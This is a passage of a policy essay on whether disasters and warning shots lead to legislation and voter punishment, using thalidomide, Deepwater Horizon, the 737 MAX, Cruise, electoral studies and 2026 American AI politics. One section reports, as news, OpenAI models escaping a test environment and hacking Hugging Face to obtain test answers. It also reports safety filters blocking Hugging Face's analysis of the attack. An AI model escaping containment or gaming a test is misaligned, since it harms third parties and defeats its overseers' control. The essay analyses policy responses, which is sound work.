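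All four conditions were present, although the organized group was little more than a senator and his staff. The ready-made bill mattered most, because it largely determined what the law said. Thalidomide was an effective sedative but unsafe, yet the law's most important new requirement was proof that a drug is effective, which Kefauver had wanted before he heard of thalidomide. Congress also added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted after the scandal. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, notes that Congress left out most of the measures on price competition. The industry disliked those measures most, so dropping them made a unanimous vote much easier.

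The law had drawbacks. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after, though these figures don't show how many of the missing drugs would have been useful. In MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023), Peter Barton Hutt, a food and drug lawyer, says that Congress also put aside rules it had been considering for medical devices so that it could deal with drugs. It didn't pass device rules until 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured thousands of women.

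No American politician had vouched for thalidomide, so the case doesn't show whether voters punish failed reassurance. It does show that an official can gain from refusing to reassure the public. Kennedy gave Kelsey the highest award for federal civilian employees within weeks of the article.

### Deepwater Horizon

On March 31, 2010, President Barack Obama announced plans to open more of the American coast to oil drilling. Two days later, he told an audience in North Carolina that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills" because they were technologically very advanced. On April 20, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the British company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. Oil poured from the well for 87 days.

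The conditions for a strong law looked good. The dead were identifiable men with families, fishermen couldn't work, almost everyone blamed BP, and environmental groups were well organized. The House of Representatives had been considering a bill on federal oil leasing since 2009, and Democrats rewrote it to include safety rules for drilling. The House passed it 209 to 193 on July 30, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012 Congress directed most of the water pollution fines from the spill to the Gulf states, but it set no new safety standards for rigs and did not raise the $75 million limit on what a company must pay for economic damage from a spill. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, an oil state, had blocked a quick vote on raising the limit while the well was still leaking.

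The Obama administration did more without Congress. It halted deepwater drilling for several months and broke up the agency that had both collected money from oil companies and inspected their rigs. In 2016 it issued stricter rules for preventing blowouts, which the Trump administration partly relaxed in 2019. BP was also punished in criminal and civil cases, and it eventually paid more than $60 billion in fines, compensation and cleanup costs.

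Offshore drilling still had many American defenders in the summer of 2010, unlike thalidomide in August 1962. Louisiana had suffered most from the spill, but its politicians fought the drilling halt because many of their constituents worked in the industry. This is roughly what Downs would have predicted. The nightly pictures of oil gushing from the seabed also ended when BP stopped the leak on July 15, two weeks before the House vote. In Pew Research Center polls, support for more offshore drilling fell from 63 percent in February to 44 percent in June, then recovered to 57 percent by the following March.

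On May 27 Obama said that he had been wrong to believe that oil companies had their act together on worst-case scenarios. His earlier remark in North Carolina embarrassed him and gave critics material, but most of them attacked the slow cleanup. The legislation would probably have been the same if he had never made the remark. Supporters of a stricter law lost, even though an unkept promise about rigs should, if anything, have helped them.

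### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Within weeks, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fault, if left unfixed, could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

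On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The next day, the FAA told other countries that the model was airworthy. On March 12, as European regulators were grounding it, the agency's acting head said there was "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded it a day later, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the crash to an earlier one.

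Nobody had a suitable bill ready. A House committee investigated for eighteen months, while relatives of the Ethiopian Airlines victims attended its hearings with photographs of the dead and lobbied its members. It also helped that neither party had a reason to defend the faulty flight software. On December 27, 2020, more than twenty-one months after the second crash, President Trump signed a law that made manufacturers disclose more to the FAA and tightened the agency's control over Boeing employees who certified planes on the FAA's behalf. A policy window can evidently stay open long enough to write a bill from scratch if people with a personal stake keep up the pressure.

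Passengers came back to the 737 MAX after the FAA cleared it in November 2020, and American airlines were flying it again by the end of December. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the travel site Kayak said that use of its filter for avoiding the model rose fifteenfold, but airlines kept filling the planes. This doesn't prove that travelers forgave Boeing, because most people choose a flight by price and time, and many don't know which model they will be on until they reach the gate.

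The FAA's failed reassurance did weaken its standing with foreign regulators, who had usually accepted its judgment on American planes. European regulators assessed the repaired 737 MAX themselves and cleared it about two months after the FAA did. They might have done so even if the FAA had said nothing in March 2019, since they had also learned how much of the certification it had left to Boeing. But the FAA had also given them good reason to check for themselves by calling the plane airworthy and then grounding it two days later.

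### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In July 2023 it called humans terrible drivers in full-page newspaper advertisements and said its cars had fewer collisions. In August state regulators let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at all hours, despite city officials' objections.

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still ran into her. It then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. The human driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

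On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting what had happened. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video, but that a bad internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. A year later, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending about $10 billion on it.

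Waymo, which kept its permits, grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. California's legislature did little. It passed a law letting police issue notices to driverless-car companies when their cars break traffic rules, but a bill that would have given cities more control over the cars failed.

If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it would probably have faced a recall and a few weeks of bad publicity, because the human driver had caused the accident and the victim was alive. The outcome is consistent with the experiments on nuclear managers, in which people lost much more trust in managers who hid a mistake than in those who admitted it. Cruise's advertisements may have made its managers more reluctant to describe the accident frankly, but the false report is enough to explain most of the punishment. General Motors was also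 losing a lot of money on Cruise and might have closed it anyway.

### What made the difference?

| Case | Victims | Culprit | Organized group | Bill ready | What legislators did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thalidomide | Babies, mostly abroad | Clear | Kefauver's staff | Yes | Major law in 11 weeks |
| Deepwater Horizon | Eleven workers, fishing towns | Clear | Environmental groups | Yes, partly | Little |
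| 737 MAX | 346 people | Clear | Victims' families | No | Substantial law in 21 months |
| Cruise | One unnamed woman | Disputed at first | City officials | Partly | Minor state law |

The four conditions don't predict the results very well. Deepwater Horizon met them about as fully as thalidomide did but produced far less legislation. The 737 MAX lacked a bill and still led to a serious law. A better predictor seems to be whether the people who could block a law had a strong reason to do so. Kefauver's opponents gave way once the price measures were dropped, and hardly anyone opposed better checks on flight software, but senators from oil states had much to lose from new limits on drilling. These cases raise doubts about a simple theory more than they confirm another, because there are only four of them and I set no standard for how strong a reason has to be.

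Regulators acted much faster than legislators wherever they already had the power to act. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the DMV suspended Cruise after 22 days. An AI harm could get an equally quick response only if an agency already had the authority to order the system shut down.

### The argument over warning shots

People who worry about AI disagree about whether a small disaster, or "warning shot", would lead governments to act before a much larger one. Optimists can point to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans had known for years that Soviet science was advancing, but few took it seriously until Sputnik was in orbit. An American admiral dismissed the satellite as a hunk of iron that almost anyone could launch. This did not reassure the public, and within a year Congress had passed a large education spending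 program. Thalidomide is a better example for the optimists, because Congress acted even though most of the harm happened in other countries.

Pessimists expect people to explain a warning shot away. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people will blame something other than AI, and imagines hospital failures that the press first attributes to a power outage. Others think the audience has changed since Sputnik in 1957. Americans now get their news from sources that disagree about basic facts, and people who worry about AI have very different fears, from lost jobs to human extinction, so an event that alarms one group may mean nothing to another. A warning shot could also push policy the wrong way. The United States responded to Sputnik by racing the Soviet Union, and an alarming display by a Chinese AI system might lead Washington to remove safety rules so that American companies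 could go faster.

Some people argue that nobody should wait for a warning shot, because the first serious AI accident could kill everyone. They think politicians might act earlier than they did on oil or drugs, since this danger threatens politicians personally. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. But those governments responded by building the weapons, and they failed to agree on giving them up. Critics also doubt that an argument about the future will change many people's minds, though some think a vivid scenario or film could have the same effect as a real accident.

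The four historical cases support the pessimists' doubts about what a law would say more than their doubts about whether anyone would respond. In all four, someone was punished or a rule changed. But Congress passed the drug law that Kefauver already wanted, and the Cruise accident, the only case involving modern AI, destroyed one company while the technology spread. Regulators treated the accident as a failure by Cruise and its managers, which was largely correct. After a worse accident with a different system, other AI companies would have every reason to blame the company involved, even if that explanation were wrong.

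Preparation might do more to change the law than the size of the disaster. If safety advocates have a bill that several legislators understand and opponents can tolerate, even a minor accident may be enough to pass it. Industry can prepare too, and a federal bill that preempts stricter state laws could pass after the same accident. People who reassured the public will also be ready to call the accident unforeseeable. DeLeo and colleagues note that this shifts the blame from human error to chance. That excuse will be harder to make about AI, since the heads of the leading companies have publicly warned about its risks for years.

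Some AI harms may never produce a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 dominated the news and Congress but didn't fit Birkland's definition of such an event, because it spread over many months and experts had long expected a pandemic. By early 2021, it had not produced lessons that governments could apply to similar hazards later. Gradual job losses or a slow rise in fraud from AI would resemble the pandemic more than a sudden event like an oil spill.

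### The accidents nobody remembers

Almost every example in this argument is famous because of what happened afterwards. This creates selection bias, a distortion caused by looking at unrepresentative cases. Suppose ten out of a hundred serious accidents lead to major laws. If historians remember all ten and only five of the others, a reader will think that two in three accidents change the law, when the true figure is one in ten.

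In September 2004 Hurricane Ivan set off a mudslide that toppled a Taylor Energy oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico, off the coast of Louisiana. The damaged wells leaked for more than fourteen years before a contractor working for the Coast Guard began capturing most of the oil in 2019. Few Americans have heard of the leak, and it led to no major law. It was slow, it produced no dramatic pictures, and for years the company said that very little oil was escaping.

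To avoid this bias, researchers have to start with a list of harms and check what followed each one. Birkland partly did this by counting disasters of each type and measuring how much Congress discussed them, so his data included disasters that had little effect. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, did it on a much larger scale. They used a database of 10,976 floods, earthquakes, epidemics and other natural hazards since 1970 to identify which of 85 countries had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters between 2007 and 2011. They then checked whether those countries had improved their policies for reducing disaster risk more than the others by 2015.

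About three-quarters of all the countries reported some improvement, but the number of disasters, the deaths and the economic losses made almost no difference. If anything, countries with worse disasters improved slightly less. This held for rich and poor countries and for different types of hazard.

The result should lower confidence that a disaster will bring reform, but it doesn't fully apply to technology. A flood has no manufacturer to blame, although voters can blame officials for weak defenses. Governments also graded their own policies on a scale from one to five, and the researchers averaged these grades over several years and 22 kinds of activity. A single important law could easily have little effect on such an average. Japan's overall score didn't change after the earthquake and tsunami of 2011, even though the country replaced its nuclear regulator and kept its reactors idle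 for years under new safety rules.

The AI Incident Database is the closest thing to a complete list of AI incidents. It includes many that led to no new law, so it avoids the worst of the bias toward those that did, though it still depends on press coverage.

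## Do voters punish politicians for disasters they played down?

After Fukushima, Japanese voters punished the party in office, even though a different party had given most of the reassurances. Political scientists call this retrospective voting, and have studied it for decades using floods, storms, shark attacks and Covid-19. We know a fair amount from this research about how voters respond to a harm and to the way leaders deal with it, but very few of the studies record what leaders had said beforehand.

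### Bad luck or bad performance?

Gasper and Reeves, in *Make It Rain?*, call an electorate responsive if it punishes whoever is in office when times are bad, for example by blaming a governor for flood damage. An attentive electorate instead judges what officials did, such as whether the governor sent help after the flood. To illustrate a responsive electorate, they quote former California governor Gray Davis, who told his successor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, that he would need rain in the north and a strong economy, and that he could do nothing about either.

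Voters can punish a politician for false reassurance only if they pay attention to what she said. Suppose a governor promises that a river won't flood, and it does. If voters react only to the damage, she loses as many votes as she would have without the promise. But attentive voters will also notice if she responds well to the flood, so they may forgive the promise.

The two kinds of voter can be hard to tell apart. Even a disaster nobody could have prevented may show how well an official had prepared, so voters can have good reason to punish her for it.

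### The shark attacks of 1916

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Hotels along the shore were three-quarters empty at the height of the season, and people blamed President Woodrow Wilson for not solving the problem. Presidents have no control over shark attacks, so if Wilson lost votes because of them, some voters must have punished him for bad luck. In *Blind Retrospection*, a paper first presented in 2002, Achen and Bartels argued that voters did punish him for the attacks.

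They compared Wilson's vote in four beach counties with his vote in the rest of the state, adjusting for each county's 1912 vote and the influence of local party machines. Wilson did about three percentage points worse in the beach counties than expected. Bunk, a history site, quotes their larger estimate for the beach communities, a loss of about ten points.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. On average, an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. They then repeated the New Jersey comparison of coastal and inland counties for nearly 600 state elections without a shark attack. In 32 percent of these, the coastal counties differed from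 the inland ones by at least as much as in New Jersey, and in 27 percent the difference was statistically significant.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks usually matter. They said the 1916 attacks mattered because they ruined a tourist season and people blamed the president, and that few other attacks had either effect. They also argued that coastal and inland counties in places like Texas differ politically for well-known reasons, so they would be expected to vote differently sometimes.

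The first part of this reply is fair, but the second supports their critics. If the coast and the interior often diverge for other reasons, the gap in New Jersey may have had another cause too. A sound test should find a significant effect by chance about one time in twenty, and this one did so more than one time in four. If a real shark effect would show up as significant nine times in ten, the New Jersey result multiplies the odds that the effect was real by about 3 (0.90 ÷ 0.27), rather than the 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05) expected from a sound test. Political scientists haven't settled the matter, and *American Politics Research* published another paper on it, *Beaches or Boarding?*, in February 2026.

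Even if the effect was real, it supports only the claim that harm causes backlash. Most scientists before 1916 believed that sharks left people alone unless provoked, so the deaths contradicted a reassurance from experts, not from Wilson. Achen and Bartels also found no sign that voters punished anyone for the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans, because hardly anybody blamed politicians for it. They think blame matters more than the size of the harm. Voters might therefore not punish politicians even for a large harm from AI if they think it was nobody's fault.

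### Why voters give little credit for prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether voters reward presidents for disaster spending. Healy and Malhotra combined results from more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defenses and training for firefighters. After allowing for the national swing, they checked whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more money than usual.

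Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness brought the party no measurable gain. The damage itself had no clear effect on the vote, although there were hints of one when the disaster came in the year before an election.

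Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year term and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error on the first figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is a good return. New projects may be less useful than the average one, because governments may have already done the most urgent work.

A president who spends a million dollars on disaster relief can expect to gain about 37 votes. If he spends it on flood defenses instead, he will probably prevent several million dollars of damage before the next election but gain no votes, and he loses a later chance to hand out relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

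Healy and Malhotra considered whether voters ignore prevention because its benefits arrive only after the president has left office, or because the projects are too small to notice. But voters ignored even large projects and those that the government started and finished within one term. The best clue is that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals and gave no credit for collective relief, such as clearing debris from the streets. Many of them may therefore be rewarding the money they receive more than good government.

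Politicians also get little credit for prevention because nobody can see the disaster it prevented. Suppose the governor from the earlier examples requires hospitals to test their AI programs, and a test catches the fault that would have sent home a man having a heart attack. He will never know, and the news will have nothing to report. If she skips the tests and tells everyone the programs are safe, she saves money and looks confident. It hurts her politically only if something goes wrong while she is in office and voters hold her responsible.

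Politicians will pay for prevention when voters are already worried about the danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal grants to fire departments rose sharply, mainly to prepare for terrorism, while spending to prepare for natural disasters fell. Successful reassurance makes voters worry less, which weakens politicians' incentive to pay for prevention.

### How long gratitude lasts

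In August 2002, the Elbe burst its banks in eastern Germany, about a month before a national election that Chancellor Gerhard Schröder expected to lose. His government sent 45,000 soldiers, began paying victims within days and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund. Bechtel and Hainmueller's *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* uses the flood to measure how much support a good response wins and how quickly that support fades.

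One study compared the 29 electoral districts affected by Germany's 2002 flood with the other 270. Between 1998 and 2002, Schröder's Social Democrats lost about three points in the unaffected districts and gained about four in the affected ones, so the flood response apparently gained them about seven points. The comparison is convincing because the party's vote had changed by almost exactly the same amount in both groups between 1994 and 1998, and its poll ratings in the two areas were nearly identical in July 2002, just before the flood.

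By the 2005 election, the gain had shrunk to about two points, and by 2009 it was too small to detect. Bechtel and Hainmueller consider this an upper limit on how long gratitude lasts, since few governments can hand out so much money so close to an election.

About one district in ten was affected, so the seven points came to roughly 0.7 points nationally. Schröder's coalition won only four seats more than it needed for a majority, so the flood may well have kept him in office. The true effect could be larger, because voters elsewhere also saw him in his rubber boots on television, and a comparison between districts can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere.

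Schröder had also broken a specific promise. In 1998 he pledged to bring unemployment below 3.5 million and told voters to throw him out if he failed. By early 2002 it was 4.3 million. His poor poll ratings before the flood suggest that many voters intended to throw him out, although they would have disliked high unemployment anyway. But a month of visible competence after the flood was enough to keep him in office.

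If voters forget most of their gratitude in three years, they may also forget most of their anger at a reassurance that proved wrong. But trust asymmetry suggests that the anger may last longer, and opponents have good reason to prolong it. Nobody has measured how fast this anger fades, as researchers have for gratitude.

### How voters divide the blame

When an American state suffers a disaster, the governor can ask the president for a disaster declaration, which makes federal aid available. The president can refuse. Gasper and Reeves used these decisions to test whether voters know who is responsible for what. They studied county results in elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and recorded storm damage, successful requests and refusals in the six months before each vote. The table shows their estimates in percentage points.

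| What happened | Effect on the governor's vote | Effect on the president's vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storms caused $20,000 of damage per 10,000 people | −1.3 | −0.25 |
| The president granted the governor's request | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| The president refused the request | +2.7 | −0.9 |

Voters punished both the president and the governor for the weather, but they usually responded much more strongly to the decisions each made about aid. When the president refused a governor's request, the governor gained votes for asking and the president lost votes for refusing, even though no money arrived. The size of the governors' gains is open to doubt because Healy and Malhotra found no comparable reward for governors when federal relief money did arrive. The estimates are also uncertain because presidents don't grant or refuse aid at random.

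If voters reason this way about AI, a president takes a political risk by preempting state AI laws. After a harm, a governor whose law he had overridden could say that she had tried to prevent it, much like a governor whose request for disaster aid he had refused. But voters would then be punishing him for overriding the law, and they might punish him just as much if he had never said that AI was safe.

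### Trump's reassurances about Covid-19

Covid-19 comes closest to a real test of reassurance before a national vote. On January 22, 2020, two days after laboratory tests confirmed the first American case, President Trump said in a television interview that the country had the virus totally under control. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election* (Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth, 2020) lists his later statements. On February 10, he said many people thought the virus would go away in April with the heat. On February 26, he predicted that the fifteen known cases would soon be close to zero. He said on April 3 that the virus was going away, and in October, after catching it himself, that it was disappearing. The United States had recorded more than 232,000 Covid-19 deaths by Election Day, according to *Nail in the Coffin or Lifeline?* (Algara, Amlani and colleagues, 2022).

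Trump had been more worried in private. On February 7 he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu. On March 19, in another recorded interview, he said, "I wanted to always play it down. I still like playing it down." He said he didn't want to create a panic. The recordings came out on September 9, eight weeks before the election. They gave voters evidence that he had withheld alarming information, which Peter Sandman thinks is the offense that does the most lasting damage.

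The polls don't show an obvious penalty for playing down the pandemic. Trump's approval rating in Gallup's polls reached 49 percent in late March, after two months of reassurances, and fell to 38 percent by the end of June. Deaths passed 100,000 in that period, but the police killing of George Floyd and the protests that followed dominated the news in June. Nearly 60 percent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling the pandemic, and Baccini and colleagues report that this figure hardly changed in the five months before the election, which include the release of the recordings. Most people who would have been outraged by the recordings probably disapproved already.

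Trump's supporters may not have thought his reassurances had failed. In a Gallup survey, 25 percent of Republicans were worried about catching the virus, compared with almost 80 percent of Democrats. Those who believed him when he said the danger was small may have kept believing it as the death toll rose. If so, his reassurances protected him from some of the blame by making the harm seem smaller.

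### Did Covid cost Trump the election?

The SMU Tower Center (2020), a policy institute at Southern Methodist University, published survey evidence that Trump's handling of the pandemic played a crucial role in his defeat. Surveys can't fully establish this, because people who dislike a president for other reasons also tend to say he handled a crisis badly. Other researchers therefore checked whether he lost more votes in the places that suffered most, but they disagree even about whether he lost any votes because of the pandemic.

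Baccini and colleagues compared changes in Trump's vote between 2016 and 2020 across 2,586 counties. Trump lost an extra 0.13 points in counties with 100 more Covid cases per 10,000 people than others in their state, a result of borderline statistical significance. The researchers worried that this estimate was misleading because Republican counties may have taken fewer precautions and so had more cases. So they counted only the differences in cases that could be explained by meatpacking plants, where workers stand close together in the cold and the virus spread quickly. The estimated loss then rose to 1.2 points.

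The average county had about 244 cases per 10,000 people, so on these estimates Trump lost between 0.3 and 3 points because of local outbreaks. The larger figure depends on the assumption that counties with meatpacking plants would otherwise have shifted in the same way as similar counties without them.

The paper's estimates don't support its best-known conclusion, that Trump would probably have won with 5 percent fewer cases. In an average county, 5 percent fewer cases means about 12 fewer per 10,000 people, which would have gained him between 0.02 and 0.15 points. He lost Wisconsin, one of the states the paper says he would have won, by about 0.6 points. The calculation seems to treat percentage points as proportions, which makes the effect a hundred times too large.

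Research summarized by the LSE (2022) found that Trump improved on his 2016 vote in counties where Covid was more severe. It suggests that voters there worried about the economy and that many of them preferred the candidate who wanted fewer restrictions. *Covid-19 and the 2020 presidential election* (Mitchell, 2022) found that deaths in a county slightly discouraged people from turning out for Joe Biden, so Covid's effect on Biden's turnout didn't cost Trump the election.

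These studies measure severity differently and adjust differently for the kinds of people who live in each county. Small differences like these can reverse the result when the effect is small, as it probably was. Local severity also shaped people's experience of the pandemic less than local flooding shapes their experience of a flood. Voters in lightly affected counties still wore masks, kept their children home from school and saw Trump on television.

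National polls give a rough idea of the total effect. Biden led Trump by around five points in February 2020, before most Americans were thinking about Covid, and he won in November by 4.5. If the February polls were accurate, the pandemic and everything else that happened that year had almost no net effect on the margin. But polls overstated Biden's lead by about four points that autumn. If they were equally wrong in February, the margin moved three or four points against Trump during the year, which was more than enough to cost him the election.

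### A reassurance that failed without costing votes

South Korea offers a contrast. On February 13, 2020, President Moon Jae-in told business leaders that the COVID-19 outbreak would end before long. Within a week, a large cluster of cases appeared in Daegu, and opponents mocked his prediction. His government responded with mass testing and contact tracing, and by mid-April the country was reporting only a few dozen new cases a day.

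Moon's Democratic Party began the year facing a weak economy and several scandals, which seemed to point to terrible election results, according to Think Global Health. But in the national election on April 15, two months after Moon's reassurance had publicly failed, the party won a historic victory, taking 180 of 300 seats together with its sister party.

Moon then stopped predicting an early end to the outbreak and concentrated on containing the virus, while Trump kept saying for another eight months that it would disappear. The two countries differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that Trump's persistence hurt him. But it fits the evidence from German floods and American storms, where voters cared a great deal about the response.

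### Why these studies can't isolate the reassurance

The 2020 county studies compare places with more and less Covid. Trump's reassurances reached all of them, so the results don't show any votes he lost everywhere because of them. The flood and storm studies measure damage and aid, but not what politicians had said about the risk. Researchers face the same difficulty with the Baden-Württemberg election after Fukushima, and with any attempt to explain the 2026 midterms by Trump's remarks about AI.

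A better comparison would be between politicians who face a similar harm but talk about it differently, and American governors in 2020 came close to that. Eleven states elected governors that November, and all nine incumbents who ran were re-elected. Mike Parson of Missouri had refused to order people to wear masks statewide, and had said in July that children who caught the virus at school would get over it. He won 57 percent of the vote, almost exactly Trump's share there. Roy Cooper of North Carolina had imposed a mask order and kept many businesses closed for months. He won by more than four points while Biden narrowly lost the state, but Cooper had also outperformed his party's presidential candidate in 2016. With so few governors, a penalty of two or three points could easily go unnoticed, but one large enough to unseat Parson would probably have been visible.

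## What have American leaders said about AI risk, and what harms became visible in 2026?

British ministers spent years calling beef safe before the harm appeared. In the United States in 2026, the order was partly reversed. The best-known AI incident of the year happened in July, and President Trump made his most sweeping dismissals of AI risk in September. The order matters because a harm can break a promise of safety only if the promise came first.

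### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 9, AI models that OpenAI was testing began to leave their test environment, and on July 11 they attacked Hugging Face, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nobody had told the models to do this, and they were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, meaning software that carries out a long series of actions without human direction. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. On July 21, OpenAI said the attackers were its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Altman called it "a significant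 security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

Some security experts had said it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act, and Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the Hugging Face incident was that event. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, since very little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island, and the known damage at Hugging Face was also small compared with what people feared might happen next time.

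On July 22, one day after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). They had presumably started on the bill before the admission, much as Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill when the thalidomide story broke. Greg Casar, another Democratic representative, demanded mandatory independent testing. The White House did not respond to a request for comment that day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026).

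The incident also strengthened the case for fewer safeguards. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with American AI models, their safety features blocked the requests, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. The company used a Chinese model instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's permission. Within a week, Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to promote open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

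### Was the incident overblown?

Many people, including some of Platformer's readers, thought the attack was a marketing stunt. That is hard to believe, as Platformer's columnist replied, because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and had to explain itself to a business partner that had already called in law enforcement. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, but the facts he relies on aren't in dispute.

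Klonick, a law professor, makes a better argument. She accepts that the attack happened and doesn't think OpenAI staged it, but she objects to the company's description of it as the work of models so capable that they fought their way out. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test, and Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the result "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On this view, OpenAI was careless, and its apology also served as an advertisement. Klonick worries that Congress will respond with kill switches when it needs more ordinary rules, such as incident reporting, outside audits of how companies run their tests, and liability for harm to others.

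Her proposals are sensible, but the incident could reflect both carelessness and a capable model. Someone may have failed to contain the model properly, but a weaker one couldn't have used that lapse to break into another company. Marius Hobbhahn, whose firm Apollo Research tests models for AI companies, stressed that no human was involved and that nobody intended the attack, and both facts remain true even if the containment was shoddy.

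The disagreement matters politically because it let people who didn't want to blame AI blame OpenAI's engineers instead. California's regulators had similarly treated the Cruise accident as one company's failure.

### What Trump said in September

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems do what people intend, responded with an estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is more than 10 percent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

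Trump's replies came over the following two weeks:

- **September 10.** Reporters in Dallas asked whether he was concerned that AI might lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.
- **September 13.** He said that "negative forces" were predicting things that won't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On the flight home from Ireland he denied that he was downplaying the concerns, and said AI would bring "more good than bad", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).
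- **September 14.** He posted that an AI takeover, "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". The only guardrail AI needed, he added, was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which the country already had. Both posts appear in an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).
- **September 21.** He said that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), from a left-leaning news site.
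- **September 22.** He told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology, not rein it in, and that American government documents would now call it "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

Most of these are categorical reassurances. "More good than bad" is much weaker, since it would be true of a technology that did great damage and slightly more good. Vice President JD Vance was more careful, saying on September 14 that there were obviously risks, that the administration was concerned, and that it wanted to regulate "smartly".

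### His reasons, and Jensen Huang's support

Trump's main reason was China. He put the American lead at about a year and said the country would be in a very bad position if it lost. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on September 13. He also said only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

His other reason was economic. In his June executive order on AI, he credited his cuts to regulation with "tremendous technological growth and economic investment". In September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. He compared the people who wanted guardrails with those who had warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax.

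Neither reason shows that AI is safe. If slowing down would hand the lead to China, that is a drawback whether or not AI is dangerous. A president could say that the danger is real but losing would be worse, without promising safety that later events could disprove. Trump took a political risk that his argument about China didn't require. Altman answered the argument directly that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

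Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has also described the risks of AI as overblown. On September 14, Trump phoned him during a podcast interview. Huang put the president on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism. Huang knows the technology far better than Trump does, but his company would lose chip sales in a slowdown.

### The companies' warnings, and why people distrusted them

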